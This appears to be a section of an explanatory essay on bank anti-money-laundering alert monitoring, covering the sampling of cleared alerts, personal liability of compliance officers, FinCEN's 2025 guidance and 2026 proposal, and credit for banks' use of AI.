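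Whistleblower protection is meant for cases in which managers suppress a warning. In 2013 Howard Wilkinson, who ran a trading desk for Danske Bank in the Baltic states, warned executives in Copenhagen about suspicious customers at the bank's Estonian branch. The bank later found that foreign customers had moved about €200 billion through the branch between 2007 and 2015, and considered much of it suspicious. American law now offers whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money the government collects in large money-laundering cases. The award could take years to arrive, so protection against dismissal probably matters more to an employee deciding whether to speak up.

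These safeguards mostly help to find launderers whom the bank has missed. Pettifer needs someone outside the bank to consider her side. In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service considers complaints from individuals and small businesses about blocked and closed accounts. It can accept evidence from the bank in confidence, so it doesn't have to show a customer a report to judge whether the bank treated her fairly. But its decision can take months, and wages are due on Friday. Only someone at the bank can release the money in time, though an external body can compensate the customer and expose a bad policy.

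### Sampling what reviewers cleared

In the earlier example of a bank with a million customers, reviewers cleared 19,061 alerts, and 80 of those alerts were about launderers. The bank doesn't know which 80, or that there are 80. It can ask a senior investigator to re-examine a random sample of 300. Each alert in the sample has a chance of 80/19,061, or about 0.42%, of being a wrong clearance. The chance that all 300 are correct is

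(1 − 80/19,061)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.28

So there is about a 72% chance that the sample contains at least one wrong clearance. The table gives the figures for other sample sizes, assuming 20 minutes per alert. The last column shows, at 95% confidence, how many wrong clearances there could still be if the investigator found none in the sample.

| Alerts sampled | Hours of work | Chance of at least one wrong clearance | Possible wrong clearances after a clean sample |
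|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 34% | up to about 560 |
| 300 | 100 | 72% | up to about 190 |
| 700 | 233 | 95% | up to about 80 |
| 1,000 | 333 | 99% | up to about 55 |

A sample of 300 cleared customers takes little work to review, but a bank shouldn't be very reassured if it turns up no launderers, since that would happen more than a quarter of the time even with 80 launderers among all the cleared customers. If the sample turns up one, the estimated total is about 64, but the true number could be anywhere from 2 to about 350.

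These figures assume that the senior investigator recognises every mistake. The wrongly cleared alerts are probably harder to judge than most, since one reviewer has already misjudged them. If the investigator recognises only half of them, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 falls from 72% to about 47%.

Random samples are also bad at catching corruption. If an account manager has talked a reviewer into clearing five alerts, a sample of 300 has only about an 8% chance of including one of them. A bank can look for such alerts where they are likely to be, such as among those cleared in under a minute or after a call from the account manager. It can also check the cleared alerts with the highest scores. If the top 1,000 contain 30 of the 80 launderers, a sample of 300 from that group would include about nine. But the bank would learn little from that sample about the other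 18,061 cleared alerts, so it needs a random sample as well.

None of this finds launderers who never triggered an alert. The same example has 200 such launderers among about 979,000 customers, so a random sample of 300 would have only a 6% chance of including one. Reviewers would use their time better by testing just below the thresholds, as U.S. Bank did. Suppose 5% of the alerts above a $30,000 cash limit lead to a report, and 6% of the accounts just below it also deserve one. Then either the limit is too high or cash totals are a poor way to tell these customers apart.

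The bank should decide beforehand what result would make it change the limit, and tell its auditor. U.S. Bank got far worse results than these and ended the tests.

### Personal liability

Even a very large fine on a bank falls mainly on its shareholders, who had no part in the decision. Regulators have therefore also tried to hold individuals accountable.

Part 504 of New York's financial regulations, in force since 2017, requires the board or a senior officer to sign a yearly confirmation that the institution's transaction monitoring meets the state's standards. The signer must state that they have reviewed the necessary documents and taken the steps needed to confirm compliance. The rule covers banks chartered in New York, the New York branches of foreign banks, and money transmitters and cheque cashers licensed in the state. These institutions must document their thresholds and the assumptions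 behind them, and test the system from end to end.

This comes close to meeting the tracing condition, because a person who has to sign in April has a good reason to learn beforehand how the system works. If the whole board signs, however, each director may assume that another one understands it. New York also softened the rule before adopting it, dropping two provisions from the 2015 draft. One would have forbidden banks from weakening their monitoring because they had too few staff to review the alerts, and the other threatened criminal penalties for false certifications.

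FinCEN has penalised individuals after the event. In 2014 it imposed a $1 million penalty on Thomas Haider, who had been chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a money-transfer company. Fraudsters had collected money from their victims through MoneyGram's outlets. Haider argued that the law on compliance programmes applied only to companies, but a federal court disagreed. He settled in 2017, paying $250,000 and agreeing to a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. He accepted responsibility for failing to cut off outlets after seeing strong signs that they were part of the fraud. He had also set up the programme so that the staff who filed suspicious activity reports generally didn't get the fraud department's information.

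Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, paid $450,000 in 2020 over the bank's limits on alerts. According to FinCEN, his subordinates and regulators had warned him about the limits.

Britain assigns responsibility in advance. Under the senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and one senior manager must be responsible for the bank's controls against financial crime. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager, but must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. The money laundering reporting officer (MLRO) is also a senior manager under the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority had already used the previous system to fine Steven Smith, the former MLRO of Sonali Bank's British arm, £17,900 and bar him from such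 posts.

The compliance officer could become another crumple zone, because an officer who has asked three times for more staff and been refused may still be the easiest person to punish when a launderer gets through. Personal penalties can also make defensive reporting worse. An officer who could lose their career over one missed launderer, but loses nothing by reporting an innocent customer, has even more reason than the bank to report everyone.

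Regulators can reduce both problems by penalising people for ignoring warnings rather than for every launderer they miss. The cases against Haider and LaFontaine fit this fairly well, since both men had received warnings and could have acted on them. The British approach has the further advantage that it can penalise the executive who refused to pay for the staff.

### Should a bank write down why it did not report?

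While individuals face these penalties, American regulators have been asking less of banks. In October 2025, FinCEN and four other federal regulators issued guidance that banks need not document a decision against reporting (FinCEN, 2025). FinCEN had encouraged but not required such records since 2006. Under the same guidance, a bank doesn't have to separately review a customer after reporting her, as long as its ordinary controls would pick up further suspicious activity.

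The main argument for this is that it saves time. The 19 American banks in the 2017 survey reviewed about 16 million alerts that year. Two minutes of writing for each would take more than 500,000 hours, which reviewers could spend on the alerts instead. Reviewers who write for an examiner also tend to use safe, standard phrases that are of little use.

If a reviewer clears an alert without recording a reason, an auditor can re-examine the customer's payments but can't see what the reviewer knew, such as that a lease existed or that an account manager had called. The bank also loses a way to find badly designed rules, since hundreds of alerts cleared for the same reason often point to one.

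The guidance is defensible as a legal minimum because banks can still ask for more, and a bank that insulates its detection should. The account manager can't challenge a clearance, the customer doesn't know about it, and the public can't see it, so the reviewer's reason is one of the few things an outsider can check. A one-sentence reason with a link to the evidence would usually be enough.

### The April 2026 proposal

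FinCEN's proposal separates the design of a bank's programme from how the bank runs it. A bank would have to "establish" a programme with risk-based controls, independent testing, a compliance officer in the United States and staff training, then "maintain" it by carrying it out in all material respects. Once a bank had properly established its programme, regulators could take major action under the programme rule only over a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out.

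FinCEN says a bank could be failing to carry out its programme if, for example, it consistently ignores warnings that the programme is seriously deficient, or uses monitoring systems that miss material volumes or types of transactions. The unmonitored payments at TD Bank and the limits at U.S. Bank would very probably qualify. The proposal doesn't change criminal liability, and a bank that doesn't update its programme when its risks change could lose the protection. Because the protection applies to actions under the programme rule, it doesn't seem to excuse a bank from its separate duty to report a particular suspicion.

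The protection matters more when the interference is small. An account manager who gets five alerts deleted at an otherwise well-run bank has probably not caused a systemic failure. A regulator could still raise the matter informally, but the bank would have less to fear from that.

Banks like the proposal. The Clearing House (2026), a bank association, and the Bank Policy Institute jointly filed a letter praising the move away from "check-the-box" compliance and towards focusing on higher-risk customers. FinCEN argues that banks know their customers and risks better than the government does, so examiners shouldn't replace a bank's reasonable judgement with their own. Takáts's model offers some support too, because a bank that fears punishment for every small lapse has reason to report everybody. CSBS, the association of state bank regulators, also favours judging design and operation separately.

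*Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a comment from FDD, a Washington think tank on national security, objects that a sanctioned company or a drug cartel doesn't need a systemic failure, only one gap at one bank. It cites a Chinese network that allegedly moved $92 million through branches of three large banks in North Carolina. FDD wants regulators to be able to act whenever a programme misses activity linked to the government's stated priorities, even if the rest of the programme works. That goes rather far, because even a good programme will miss some launderers, and a bank that could face action over any of them would again have reason to report nearly everyone.

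Transparency International U.S.'s *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) suggests a more workable change. The anti-corruption group asks FinCEN to state that a failure in one high-risk part of a bank can be significant, and that repeated smaller failures can add up to a significant one. It argues that banks more often miss corrupt money because staff close alerts too quickly or ignore warning signs than because the bank lacks a written policy. Under this change, five deleted alerts could count as a significant failure if they all concerned the same private-banking team.

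The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which generally favours lighter regulation, worries instead that a test of effectiveness may be more subjective than clear rules and could leave banks less sure whether they are complying.

The proposal would also require bank regulators to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before major supervisory action, except in urgent cases. This could make decisions more consistent. FDD supports the idea but says FinCEN, which reportedly lost 11% of its workforce in a year, needs more staff first. CSBS would make the consultation optional.

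### Credit for using AI

Under FinCEN's proposal, its director would consider whether a bank had used innovative tools with demonstrable results when deciding whether to act against it. The examples include "effective use of artificial intelligence". FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents AI as one factor among several, alongside useful information for the police, and the proposal doesn't require any bank to adopt it. Separately, FinCEN says that banks which experiment responsibly with new technology will face no extra risk of major action solely for having used it.

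There is a reasonable case for giving banks credit for the additional launderers a new model finds. Suppose the model finds 50 whom the old rules missed, but misses two whom the old rules would have caught. An examiner can easily point to the two, so a cautious bank might keep the worse system. Giving credit for the 50 corrects this. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) also wrote to FinCEN strongly supporting AI in banks.

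It is hard to show that the use of AI was effective. Suppose a bank's new model cuts monthly alerts from 10,000 to 4,000. The model may have learned to recognise innocent customers, or someone may have made it less sensitive. Transparency International U.S. warns about this, and about banks using AI to justify cutting staff or weakening human review. It asks FinCEN to say that fewer alerts or reports don't by themselves show that a programme works. Agreement between the bank's own reviewers and the model can't settle the question, because the reviewers may be deferring to its judgement.

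Testing the 6,000 alerts that disappeared would settle much of the question. If FinCEN gave credit only to banks that had run such a test and let an independent person check it, the incentive would favour better detection. As written, the proposal does not define what counts as a demonstrable result.

The rule does not appear to be final. The comment period closed on 9 June 2026, and in late October Morrison Foerster still described both this rule and the Federal Reserve's matching one as proposals. FinCEN wants to give banks 12 months to comply after it issues the final rule, so the new requirements are unlikely to apply before December 2027.

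### Guidance on models

The current federal guidance on models, from April 2026, is in effect and gives sound advice on validation, but it is weak. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also replaced a 2021 statement on managing the risks of anti-money-laundering models, but offers nothing as specific.

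Banks have complained for years that examiners apply rules designed for financial models to anti-money-laundering software, and FinCEN says it shares some of these concerns. If changing a threshold takes six months of paperwork, a bank may keep a bad one. In a June letter, The Clearing House (2026) and the Bank Policy Institute asked for expectations better suited to anti-money-laundering work.

The guidance also excludes the fixed rules that still raise many alerts and the generative AI and agents that could soon be clearing them, leaving banks to rely on their own risk management for these systems. The OCC said in April that the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Until they issue more specific guidance, a bank that lets a language model close alerts has to set most of its own standards, although New York's rule on testing and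 documentation still applies to the institutions it covers.

### When insulation is acceptable

A bank has a good case for keeping interested people away from its alerts if it meets these conditions:

- One named officer understands how often the system is wrong and has agreed to answer for it. Without such a person, the bank fails the tracing condition, and the blame tends to fall on whichever reviewer clicked last.
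- Independent reviewers have the time, information and authority to reverse the system, and one of them can release a frozen account the same day. Pettifer's staff can't wait for an ombudsman.
- The restrictions cover thresholds, exemptions and customer profiles as well as alerts, and the bank has decided in advance what test results would make it change a threshold. U.S. Bank's limits lasted because nobody had to act on the results.
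- Every clearance and every change of settings leaves a reason in a log that nobody can edit. American law doesn't require a reason for not reporting, so the bank has to require it.
- Somebody outside the compliance department samples the cleared alerts and checks that all payments reach the software. Compliance officers can also gain from having fewer alerts.
- Penalties follow power and warnings, so that they reach an executive who refused to hire reviewers before they reach an officer who asked for them.
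- A customer who loses access to her money can complain to an outside body that is able to see the confidential file. She can't correct a mistake that the bank may not describe to her.
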